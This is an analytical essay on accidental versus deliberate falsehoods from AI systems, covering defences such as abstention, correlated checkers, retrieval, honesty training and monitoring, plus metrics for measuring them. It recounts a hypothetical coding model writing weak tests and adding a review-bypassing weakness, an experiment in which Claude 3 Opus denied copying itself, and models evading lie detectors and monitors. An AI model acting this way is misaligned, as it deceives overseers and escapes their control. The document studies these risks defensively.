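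NIST's definitions leave a smaller gap. Besides data poisoning, they cover indirect prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in material that a system is likely to retrieve. The wristband page doesn't fit that definition because it needed only a false claim. But NIST also describes prompt injection more generally, as changing a system's input so that the system behaves in unintended ways, which could cover the page.

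A separate entry for each party, as in the test of the nine incidents, would avoid most of these difficulties.

### Could an accidental falsehood cause a catastrophe?

Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allows eventual recovery. None of the accidental falsehoods described so far did harm close to that scale. One might do so mainly if a single model's error affected a very large number of decisions at once.

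NIST warns about "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model for important decisions and so become more likely to fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each ask an AI system about a dose, and each has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer. If the errors are independent, about ten hospitals will get a wrong answer, and the chance of more than 30 doing so is less than one in a million. If all the hospitals use one model that gives everyone the same answer, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 get a wrong answer.

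Real systems would probably fall between these extremes. The usual measure of how far the number of wrong answers varies around its average is:

standard deviation = √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Here n is the number of hospitals, p is each one's chance of a wrong answer, and ρ is the correlation between any two hospitals' errors. With no correlation, the standard deviation is about 3. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 32, and a perfect correlation raises it to about 99. Even a weak correlation therefore makes very bad outcomes much more likely without changing the average.

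The software packages that models repeatedly invented are good evidence that a model's errors can recur. There is much less evidence about whether an error would get past everyone who relies on the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early findings that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept its output without enough scrutiny. But a pharmacist might still question the dose, and news of the first few injuries could alert the other hospitals.

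Shah and colleagues consider it fairly implausible that a mistake alone could cause severe harm, by which they mean an incident that significantly harms humanity. Where attackers are a concern, defences strong enough to stop them should also stop honest errors. Elsewhere, safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They identify two settings where it is most plausible:

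- An AI system doing original research might develop a harmful technology without realising the danger. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Scientists have already warned about it, but a system might have created it unwittingly if they hadn't.
- Armed forces might deploy an unreliable system because they feared falling behind a rival, in a setting where a single error could be extremely costly.

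In the first setting, the accidental falsehood might be an assurance that a new organism is safe. In the second, it might be a report of an attack that isn't happening. Both examples are conjectures and aren't based on any incident.

The general argument for optimism is reasonable but depends on the defences being independent. If a hospital uses the same model to suggest a dose and check it, the check may miss an error in the suggestion. The past record is also less reassuring than it sounds because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, it partly reflects their high threshold for severe harm.

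### Could a deliberate one?

People could use AI persuasion to destabilise a democracy. Strong laboratory evidence shows that models can change minds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one study in which conversations with AI systems shifted people's beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for conversations with other people. Another found that persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training.

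Evidence of large effects outside the laboratory is scarce. According to the same report, only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated, and reaching an audience often costs more than writing the message. The later experiments with elite debaters and covert chatbots do not show large, lasting effects either. Any inference from these results to the collapse of a democracy is still conjecture.

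A deceiver who targets a few important officials doesn't need to persuade the public. In one experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 108 people worked through realistic scenarios with documents of 40,000 words, and an AI system trying to sabotage their work raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. This is more relevant to officials than a survey of political opinions, because the participants had to make decisions from more material than they could easily check. But the experiment didn't compare the AI system with a human saboteur. The participants also had just $30 at stake, and officials facing a possible disaster would probably check more.

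The model itself could also deceive the people overseeing it. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that writes code and earns rewards when its changes go into use:

1. It learns to get changes accepted, not to write good code.
2. It takes shortcuts and writes weak tests, so reviewers see passing results and don't notice the problems.
3. Reassured, the developers give it more permissions and less oversight.
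4. It adds a weakness that lets it put code into use without review.

The passing tests serve the same purpose as a false statement to the reviewers. On a larger scale, a system might use such deception to keep control of resources that people would otherwise take away.

Shah and colleagues name three conditions for this kind of deception. They think future models are very likely to be able to plan, and they describe flawed rewards as very common. They rate the third condition, that a model comes to pursue an unwanted goal over a long period, as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. As of 2025, they had not seen training produce such a goal by accident.

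Experiments provide clearer evidence that models can deceive an overseer than that they would choose to. In one test, researchers told Claude 3 Opus to pursue its goal at all costs. When a user posing as management asked how a copy of the model had ended up on another server, the model favoured a vague answer in its written reasoning, then denied being able to copy itself. Because the researchers supplied the goal, the test provides little evidence about whether a model would develop one on its own.

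Planted falsehoods could also spread through shared models. If thousands of hospitals relied on a medical model like the one Alber and colleagues poisoned, an attacker could choose which error reached all of them. It is still unclear whether an outsider could poison a widely used model this way.

### Does sorting by intent hide failures of the whole system?

Some safety specialists think intention is the wrong place to start. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI developers often equate safety with a system doing what its makers intended. Safety engineers also ask what harm the system could do while working as intended. For example, a self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn, but it also needs a separate safety rule against changing lanes if that would force another driver to brake or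 swerve sharply.

A shopping chatbot might similarly be designed to answer from the most relevant web page. In the Apollo 9 case, it could have met that requirement, since the seller's page was probably the most relevant. An investigator who looked only for bad intent would find the seller and might stop there, leaving the search ranking, the lack of a check on the source and the confident presentation of the answer unfixed.

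Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, add that such failures can make later errors harder to notice. They call it "legitimacy laundering" when a cited document lends authority to a conclusion it doesn't support. They also describe how a long run of satisfactory answers could lead people to trust a system too much, and to discover this only when a serious error gets through. Their article offers a way of thinking about deployed systems but doesn't measure how common these failures are.

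Shah and colleagues at DeepMind divide risks by who has bad intent for a practical reason: the remedies differ. Intent also matters in an analysis of the whole system, because a weakness that rarely causes trouble by chance may do so more often if somebody is looking for it. Khlaaf also draws a distinction, using "safety" for protecting the world from a system and "security" for protecting a system from the world, but accepts that a security threat can be a type of hazard. An analyst could therefore start with the hazard, a shopper believing in a product that doesn't exist, and trace both the accidental and the deliberate ways it could arise.

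The objection is stronger when people use the categories to decide what to leave out. Shah and colleagues set aside mistakes as less likely to cause severe harm, and structural risks as harder for a developer to address. In both areas, harm can occur without any person or system wanting or expecting it. One laboratory can reasonably narrow its work like this, but if regulators and other developers all did the same, nobody would be responsible for looking for an error shared by a thousand hospitals.

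## Do the two kinds need different defences?

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind expect ordinary safety engineering to cope with mistakes because nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards. Suppose a hospital checks each AI answer twice, and each check misses 10% of false statements. If the misses are independent, only 1% of accidental falsehoods get past both checks, but a falsehood built to pass both gets through every time.

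An adversary who can keep trying doesn't need to know how the checks work. If each reworded version has an independent 1% chance of passing, 100 versions give a 63% chance of at least one passing. Accidental errors don't change in response to being caught.

### How independent are the checks?

Even for accidents, the 1% is optimistic if AI models do the checking. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For two checks that each miss a share p of falsehoods, with a correlation of ρ between their misses:

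share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 10% and ρ at 0.56, both checks miss about 6%.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Changing the type of checker may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge.

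A less accurate checker can be more useful if it makes different errors from the model it checks. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, although the small models were right just two-thirds of the time. On those figures, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong about 3.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. However, the small model would raise many more false alarms. The tests covered judgements about which answer was better, and checks against a court database or a drug formulary might share fewer errors.

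### Abstention and uncertainty

Training models to abstain mainly defends against accidental falsehoods. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Its main weakness is with obscure facts. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to guess about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because the training text contains nothing about an invented item but just enough about an obscure one to make a guess worthwhile.

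If they are right, planted pages can stop a model from abstaining. Before anyone had written about the Apollo 9 wristband, a model asked about it might well have said it didn't know the product. The seller's pages then gave models something to draw on. Abstention also does little about a propagandist who asks for a fake news story, because that request doesn't depend on what the model knows. Nor does it do much about a lying model, which already has the true answer and could even use "I don't know" to hide it.

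Uncertainty estimates have similar limits. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes systems that flag an answer when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. The estimate can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, the agreement between repeated answers, the model's internal activity or the model's rating of its own confidence.

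*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) tested an old model, Llama 2, with misleading material. On one set of questions, its average entropy (a measure of how widely its predictions are spread) rose from 0.39 to 0.90 when the researchers swapped the question for a different one. On another set, it rose from 0.75 to 1.10 when they scrambled the answer choices. Individual values varied so much that those for the original and altered versions overlapped considerably.

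A swapped question is also an obvious mismatch, whereas a planted page answers the user's question directly, so it could make the model more certain of the false answer. A model that lies may not be uncertain at all.

### Search, sources and labels

Citations let a reader check the documents that a model retrieves. Fan and colleagues measured the effect of web search in three-turn conversations with deliberately hard questions about law, research, medicine and coding. For the non-coding questions, an automated judge looked up the cited sources to see whether they existed and supported the claims.

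Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode from 53.8% to 38.2%. It didn't help everywhere, and Opus 4.5's rate on coding rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%. On research questions, search was better at preventing faulty references than at keeping claims faithful to their sources:

| Model | Faulty references, without and with search | Unsupported content, without and with search |
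|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking mode | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |

With search, GPT-5.2 usually cited a real paper, but the paper did not support about half of its claims. A reader who checks only that the link works would miss this. More searching may not help. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated 14 models and found that their factual accuracy fell as they searched more, even though their links still worked and were relevant.

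Retrieval also lets planted text in. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) tested ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. In August 2024, they declined to answer 31% of prompts and repeated the false claims in 18% of cases. By August 2025, they had adopted live web search, and they declined none of the prompts but repeated the false claims 35% of the time. Responses that did neither rose from 51% to 65%. In net terms, a little over half of the lost refusals became falsehoods and the rest became better answers. NewsGuard attributes the change to search, though the companies must have changed much else during that year.

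Source filtering is meant to keep the benefits of search while excluding unreliable pages. It can stop both a Pravda article and an April Fool's joke, but it won't stop a model from inventing a birthday. The evidence for it is indirect. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, which found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were sparse. Deceivers can respond to a filter by opening new sites or by getting their claims onto trusted ones. Pravda's claims, for example, have reached Wikipedia.

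Developers have to filter text before training a model on it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on false statements about capital cities, then continued training without them. During this later training, a Qwen model's false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. Training on the corresponding true statements suppressed the false answers, but a model that stated a fact correctly still didn't always make the right decision when the decision depended on that fact.

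Provenance marks are labels or digital signatures that show which tool or publisher produced something. They can expose impersonation. The false story that Meta AI credited to *Le Point* came from a video imitating the magazine. If *Le Point* signed all its videos, the missing signature could have exposed the imitation. But a mark doesn't show that a claim is true, so a properly labelled chatbot answer can still contain a hallucination. Deceivers can also use tools that add no mark. There is little evidence on how much these marks reduce deception.

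### Removing accounts

A developer that discovers an influence operation can close the operation's accounts. This works only on people who use the developer's system, so it would not have stopped the Apollo 9 seller, who needed only a website, or any accidental error.

Its effect on the people it does reach is hard to measure, because public reports describe the operations a developer has stopped but seldom what the operators did next. They may have opened new accounts or switched to an open model that nobody can take away. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's view that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse". OpenAI therefore combines account-level signals with real-time checks and different levels of access. Shah and colleagues likewise suggest restricting access for users who often trigger safety monitors.

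### Honesty training and monitoring

Honesty training rewards a model for reporting what it represents as true, including when a deployer tells it to lie. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an article based on Anthropic's documentation, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of honesty training.

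Reducing accidental falsehoods doesn't guarantee a reduction in deliberate ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts (the deployer's standing instructions). A separate Anthropic assessment found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to assert claims it knew to be false when instructed to in a system prompt.

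Penalising lies can also backfire, because a developer can penalise only the ones it detects. Suppose an undetected lie earns one point more than an honest answer, and a detected lie earns one point less. If the detector catches a share s of lies, then:

average gain from lying = (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s

A detector that catches 70% of lies makes the average gain from lying −0.4, so training should discourage lying. But if the detector catches only 20% of one kind of lie, the average gain from that kind is 0.6, and training will reinforce it if the model produces it often enough. The model doesn't have to plan this, because training selects the lies that get past the detector, much as an attacker keeps the wording that works.

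*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found this problem in experiments. In one training method, GRPO, the model keeps generating new answers and learns from their scores. When the detector used with GRPO caught less than about 70% of lies, the resulting model answered most prompts deceptively. The trained models nearly always evaded the detector. Another method, DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, produced far fewer lies.

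*AI Deception* argues that attempts to reduce deception generally select for more covert forms of it. The DPO result suggests this depends on the method. Shah and colleagues warn against routinely training a model on a monitor's verdicts, because the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour.

A monitor is a system that checks a model's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, for signs of trouble. It can catch an agent whose report contradicts its tool log, whether the agent lied or made a mistake, but it catches false claims about things outside its records less easily.

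OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It found the model better behaved than its predecessor but less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 and found no long-term strategic deception, but that is reassuring only if the monitor would have caught careful deception. Deception probes could provide further evidence, though they raise false alarms.

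The table compares the nine defences.

| Defence | Accidental falsehoods | Falsehoods people request or plant | Model lies | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained abstention | Helps when the model lacks an answer | Little effect | Little effect | Guesses about obscure facts |
| Uncertainty estimates | Help when the model is unsure | Weak against clear planted text | Weak | Confident errors |
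| Independent checking | Strong if the checks err differently | Weak if deceivers can keep testing it | Helps if the check uses outside records | Shared blind spots |
| Retrieval with citations | Large reduction in many tests | Can let planted text in | Gives readers something to check | Real source, unsupported claim |
| Source filtering | Removes jokes and poor sources | Helps against planting, not requests | No direct effect | New sites and copied claims |
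| Provenance marks | Little effect | Can expose impersonation | Little effect | A genuine label on a false claim |
| Account removal | None | Stops some users, but not outsiders | None | New accounts and other models |
| Honesty training | May reduce sycophancy | Helps models refuse instructions to lie | Directly targets them | Can teach concealment |
| Monitoring | Catches reports that contradict records | Can reveal patterns of misuse | Helps if the lie leaves evidence | Hidden reasoning |

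### More capable models

Better models make fewer accidental errors. OpenAI found that 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were wrong on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. In Fan and colleagues' harder test, the average hallucination rate without search fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2.

The same abilities help deceivers. A model with a better command of facts can write a more believable fake report, and models trained with more computing power have tended to be more persuasive. Safeguards can offset this, but a deceiver can look for a model without them.

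Greater capability can also weaken the other defences. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors than less accurate ones. Replacing both of the hospital's checkers with better models might therefore reduce each checker's errors but make the remaining ones more likely to coincide. A model's written reasoning is also less useful to a monitor when the model has more control over it.

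### Defences that work whatever the cause

There is a good argument for putting much of the effort into defences that work whatever the cause of a falsehood. If a chatbot wrongly denied a customer a refund, the customer would still get the money if the company's payment system applied the refund policy itself, whether the chatbot had misread the policy, lied for the company's benefit or followed a hidden instruction. The payment system doesn't have to recognise the falsehood, so a more convincing one wouldn't weaken the defence.

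Kasneci and Kasneci propose a similar separation for AI agents, in which the model suggests actions but a system outside it authorises them. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need approval from a person who is shown the evidence, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. They warn that human review is only nominal if the reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend, among other measures, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, verifying that its actions are safe and releasing systems in stages. These three measures would also limit the damage from a planted falsehood or a model lie.

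Checking a claim before acting on it can also work whatever caused the falsehood, if the deceiver can't alter the source used for the check. A public registry is not a reliable check for software packages that an AI has invented, because an attacker can register the invented name. A company's own list of approved packages would still block the installation.

Correcting errors quickly can also help, but only if the correction reaches the system. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several chatbots repeated misinformation before and after it published articles on the claims. Companies can act more directly. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. That fix works whatever caused the error, but only for queries that someone has reported.

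Early correction may stop one error from leading to others. In the conversations Fan and colleagues studied, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), replacing an early error with the correct fact and letting the model continue reduced the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%. Inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well, so the benefit seems to come mostly from interrupting the original error rather than from supplying the truth.

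### What organisations did after real incidents

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works*, studied how organisations and authorities responded to AI failures. They collected 9,705 news articles from three incident databases and used GPT-5-mini to extract the responses. They found responses in 6,893 articles (71%) and assigned 23,994 labels, up to five per article.

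Of those labels, 9,629 (40%) were for kinds of response missing from a list of measures that other researchers had compiled from published frameworks. The additions include withdrawing a product or restricting its use, court and regulatory action, compensation, investigation, staff training and denial of responsibility. Air Canada, for example, suspended its chatbot after the dispute over bereavement fares. The suspension would have stopped further wrong answers whether they came from a garbled rule, a bad instruction or a planted page.

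The study shows that organisations do much more in response to AI incidents than fix the model, and that some of these responses don't require a diagnosis. Despite its title, it counts what organisations did, not whether it worked. It also covers all kinds of AI incident without separating accidents from deliberate acts, so it can't show whether organisations treated the two differently. News reports probably over-represent public steps, such as withdrawals and lawsuits, over quiet changes to training data.

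Withdrawing a system removes its correct answers along with the false ones. An organisation that wants to keep its system running can use the same three defences whatever the cause of the falsehoods: limits on what the system may do, checks against records that outsiders can't change, and a quick way to correct errors. It can set these up before it knows what will go wrong.

Defences that reduce the supply of falsehoods are harder to share between the two kinds. Abstention and uncertainty estimates are aimed mainly at accidents, source filtering and account removal at human deceivers, and honesty training at model lies. Retrieval needs particular care because it can reduce one kind of falsehood while increasing another. An organisation that relied only on the shared defences would limit the harm, but a model with gaps in its knowledge would keep guessing, and a seller whose fake wristband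 had failed could start planting claims about another product.

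## Do the two kinds need different metrics?

To find out whether a defence works, an organisation has to count falsehoods before and after introducing it. The share of ordinary questions that get a false answer is a good measure of accidental falsehoods, but it can miss deliberate ones. A seller with a fake wristband only needs false answers to questions about wristbands, and a model that lies may do so only when a lie would help it achieve a goal. Such falsehoods can be common in the cases that matter and still barely change the overall share.

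### Error rates

The simplest measure of accidental falsehoods is:

error rate = false answers / all questions asked

The result depends on whether the metric counts individual claims or whole answers. OpenAI's 4.5% for GPT-5-thinking, for example, was the share of claims that were false. If each claim in a ten-claim answer independently had a 4.5% chance of being false, the answer would have a 37% chance of containing at least one falsehood.

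Low rates are also sensitive to how the developer runs the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% in September 2026, changed it to 2%, and then changed it back. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the particular run. That is too much variation for a rate of 4%, though it would be tolerable in a score of 60%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't include the number of test items. With 500 items, a rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points either way, and with 5,000 items about 0.6.

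Results differ on easy questions. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But they answered every prompt correctly on every attempt in only 80.5% to 92.4% of the groups of related prompts. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first. These aren't everyday error rates either, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

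A fixed list of questions also doesn't show how much wording affects the answers. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports tests of four older or smaller models on the same questions in seven equivalent wordings. On a test of common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% when it changed. Rewording had more effect than repetition in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. A model that passes a test may therefore give wrong answers to users who word the same questions differently.

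### What 3,000 correct answers can establish

The best way to estimate everyday error is to draw questions at random from real use. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 and finds no false answers. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the ordinary error rate is below about 0.1%. At a million questions a day, that would still allow up to 1,000 false answers. This limit holds only if the tester recognises every falsehood. If one in five goes unnoticed, the limit rises to about 0.125%.

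The result does not cover an adversary who chooses the question. Suppose one question in a million is about wristbands like the Apollo 9, and the chatbot gives the seller's false answer every time. These answers add 0.0001 percentage points to the ordinary error rate, but they mislead every shopper the seller wanted to reach. The tester's sample has only a 0.3% chance of including such a question, and the tester would need about three million random questions for a 95% chance of seeing one. Asking about wristbands directly would take a minute, but the tester would first have to guess that somebody had planted a falsehood about them.

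### Abstention and calibration

An error rate doesn't show whether a model declined the questions it couldn't answer or simply knew more. The abstention rate helps to separate the two:

abstention rate = questions declined / all questions asked

On its own, it is easy to improve by declining everything. The benchmarking company behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* therefore combines correct answers, wrong answers and refusals in two further scores:

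hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partial + declined)

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

The table shows two leading models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis publishes the net scores, Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate. The remaining figures are calculated from these and could be off by a point or two because of rounding.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
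|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly answered | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon declined to answer much more often. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which in Kalai and colleagues' scheme makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence. With a deduction of three points, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2. With no deduction, Claude Fable 5.1 would score higher.

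The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't fully answer 37 of every 100 questions. If it learned the answers to 30 of those, its hallucination rate would rise from 11% to about 40% with no extra errors, because the denominator would shrink. The model with the lowest rate also isn't necessarily the most useful. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%, but its net score wasn't in the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

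Accuracy and restraint have diverged since the benchmark began. At its launch (Artificial Analysis, 2025), Grok 4 was the most accurate model, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first overall because it hallucinated less. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis found GPT-5.5 the most accurate, at 57%, but its net score of 20 implies that it was wrong on about 37% of questions. The later scores aren't directly comparable with those at launch, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. For the same reason, Claude Fable 5.1's 22% doesn't measure its everyday error rate.

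Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. To measure it, a tester groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − stated confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, and all of it comes from the 90% confidence answers.

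Current calibration scores are harder to find than accuracy scores, and Artificial Analysis has none on its leaderboard. Earlier research cited by Shi and colleagues found that every model tested overestimated its chances of success, and that agents became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Calibration is also averaged over all the questions in a test, so a model could be 95% sure of a planted claim about one wristband and still score very well.

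### Success against a determined adversary

For deliberate falsehoods, the tester has to count attempts as well as failures:

attack success rate at budget n = targets that fail at least once in n attempts / all targets

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports attacks that try to extract unsafe help this way, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. A rate per attempt can look much more reassuring. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have needed 18 attempts for an even chance of success at the old rate and about 330 at the new one. That is a large improvement, but an automated attacker could make 330 attempts quickly.

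Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure would need fewer of them, and one who keeps repeating a trick that doesn't work would need more. The figures also cover hidden instructions rather than false claims. For planted falsehoods, a more useful measure would be the number of pages an attacker publishes or the money they spend before a chatbot repeats the claim.

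This is another reason to be careful with NewsGuard's 33%, which averages over three prompts for each claim. A user determined to get a falsehood would try the prompts in turn until one worked. To measure that user's success, a tester would count a claim as a failure if any of the three prompts produced it, which could give a figure well above 33%.

A model can state a falsehood without anyone believing it, so a study of influence also needs to measure both reach and belief change. Reach is the number of people who encounter the claim. Belief change is the shift among people who encountered it minus the shift among similar people who didn't. If the effects in the eight-week chatbot experiment held at scale, covert argument with a million people would change about 10,000 minds (1%), while open conversations with 20,000 people would change about 4,200 (21%). The total also depends on how long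 the change lasts.

### How one score can hide a rise in lying

Model lies need a measure based on contradiction, like the one Ren and colleagues use when they compare answers given under pressure with neutral ones:

lie rate = answers that contradict the model's belief / questions on which it has a stable belief

A single count of false answers can move in the opposite direction. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions under pressure and, for simplicity, are wrong whenever they don't know the answer.

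| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it knows the answer to | 600 | 900 |
| Lies about those | 60 (10%) | 270 (30%) |
| Errors from ignorance | 400 | 100 |
| All false answers | 460 | 370 |

The newer model gives fewer false answers, so a developer who tracked only the total would report progress, even though the model lies three times as often when it knows the truth. Similarly, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest. This trade-off isn't inevitable. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's technical reports, reports that Claude Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly all of Anthropic's honesty measures. It also reports that Anthropic assesses truthfulness, calibration and non-deception separately. Truthfulness there means that the model asserts only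 what it believes, even if it is wrong.

Tests built from propaganda can also mislead because they don't measure how often people ask about it. NewsGuard's 33% failure rate and Alyukov and colleagues' 5% both come from claims chosen because somebody was spreading them, and Full Fact also asked chatbots about false claims already in circulation. The amount such questions add to the everyday error rate is the failure rate multiplied by the share of all questions that concern these claims. If that share is one in 1,000, a failure rate of 33% adds 0.033 percentage points, and 5% adds 0.005. A company could fix most of these failures without users noticing any general improvement, or halve its everyday error rate and remain just as vulnerable to propaganda.

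### What 50 benchmarks leave out

Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks in April 2026 and found that all of them tested fabrication, meaning false content. Only 18% tested omission, where a model leaves out something the user needs to know. Three touched on statements that are true but misleading, but none made them its main subject.

A chatbot could mislead someone about the anxiety supplement in all three ways. It could invent a trial, describe a real trial but leave out the side effects, or correctly say that people who took the supplement felt calmer, even though people who took a placebo improved just as much. A fact-checker would find nothing false in the last answer, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants to deceive. Omissions are hard to test for because someone has to decide what the model should have mentioned, and testing for misleading truths requires judging what the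 reader would infer.

Of the 50 benchmarks, 29 concerned behavioural deception, which covers side effects of training such as ordinary hallucination, 20 concerned strategic deception, and one was ambiguous. Most (76%) tested whether a model misleads users, while 16% tested whether it misleads evaluators and 6% whether it misleads developers or the training process. Only three covered false attribution, even though studies have found that models fabricate from 6% to over 90% of citations. The survey counts benchmarks without assessing their quality, so one excellent test of omission could be more useful than several weak tests of fabrication.

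Shi and colleagues propose that every new benchmark come with a short form. The last two columns give example entries for AA-Omniscience and Ren and colleagues' test.

| Item on the form | Options | AA-Omniscience | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model misrepresents | The world, its own uncertainty, its reasoning, its sources, its abilities, its commitments or its goals | The world | Mainly its own beliefs |
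| Mechanism | Fabrication, omission or misleading truth | Fabrication | Fabrication |
| Type | Behavioural, strategic or both | Behavioural | Strategic |
| Audience | Users, evaluators or the training process | Users | Users |
| Does it vary the incentive to deceive? | Yes or no, with a description | No | Yes, pressure against neutral questions |
| Does it separate ignorance from dishonesty? | Yes or no, with the method | No | Yes, by checking beliefs first |
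| Additional notes | Free text | Penalises wrong answers | Excludes inconsistent beliefs |

The form would stop a reader from treating these two scores as measures of the same thing. It has no entry for an attacker's budget, which is consistent with the survey's decision to exclude adversarial attacks. It also lacks entries for how the testers chose their questions and how many they used, which would have helped readers interpret the Astra figures and the propaganda tests.

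### Could harm be the common measure?

There is a good case for counting harm to the person misled. An error rate gives a wrong birthday the same weight as a wrong dose. A common measure would also let a hospital compare spending on better abstention with spending on source filtering:

expected harm = people who receive the falsehood × chance that one acts on it × harm if they do

Suppose a chatbot answers a million health questions a month, 0.1% of them falsely, and 1% of the people who get a false answer are seriously harmed. That is ten people. If a seller plants a false claim about a product, and it reaches 500 people and seriously harms 2% of them, that is also ten people. The totals are equal, but they support different forecasts. If usage stays steady, the accidental total will probably stay near ten, whereas the seller can plant claims about five more products next month.

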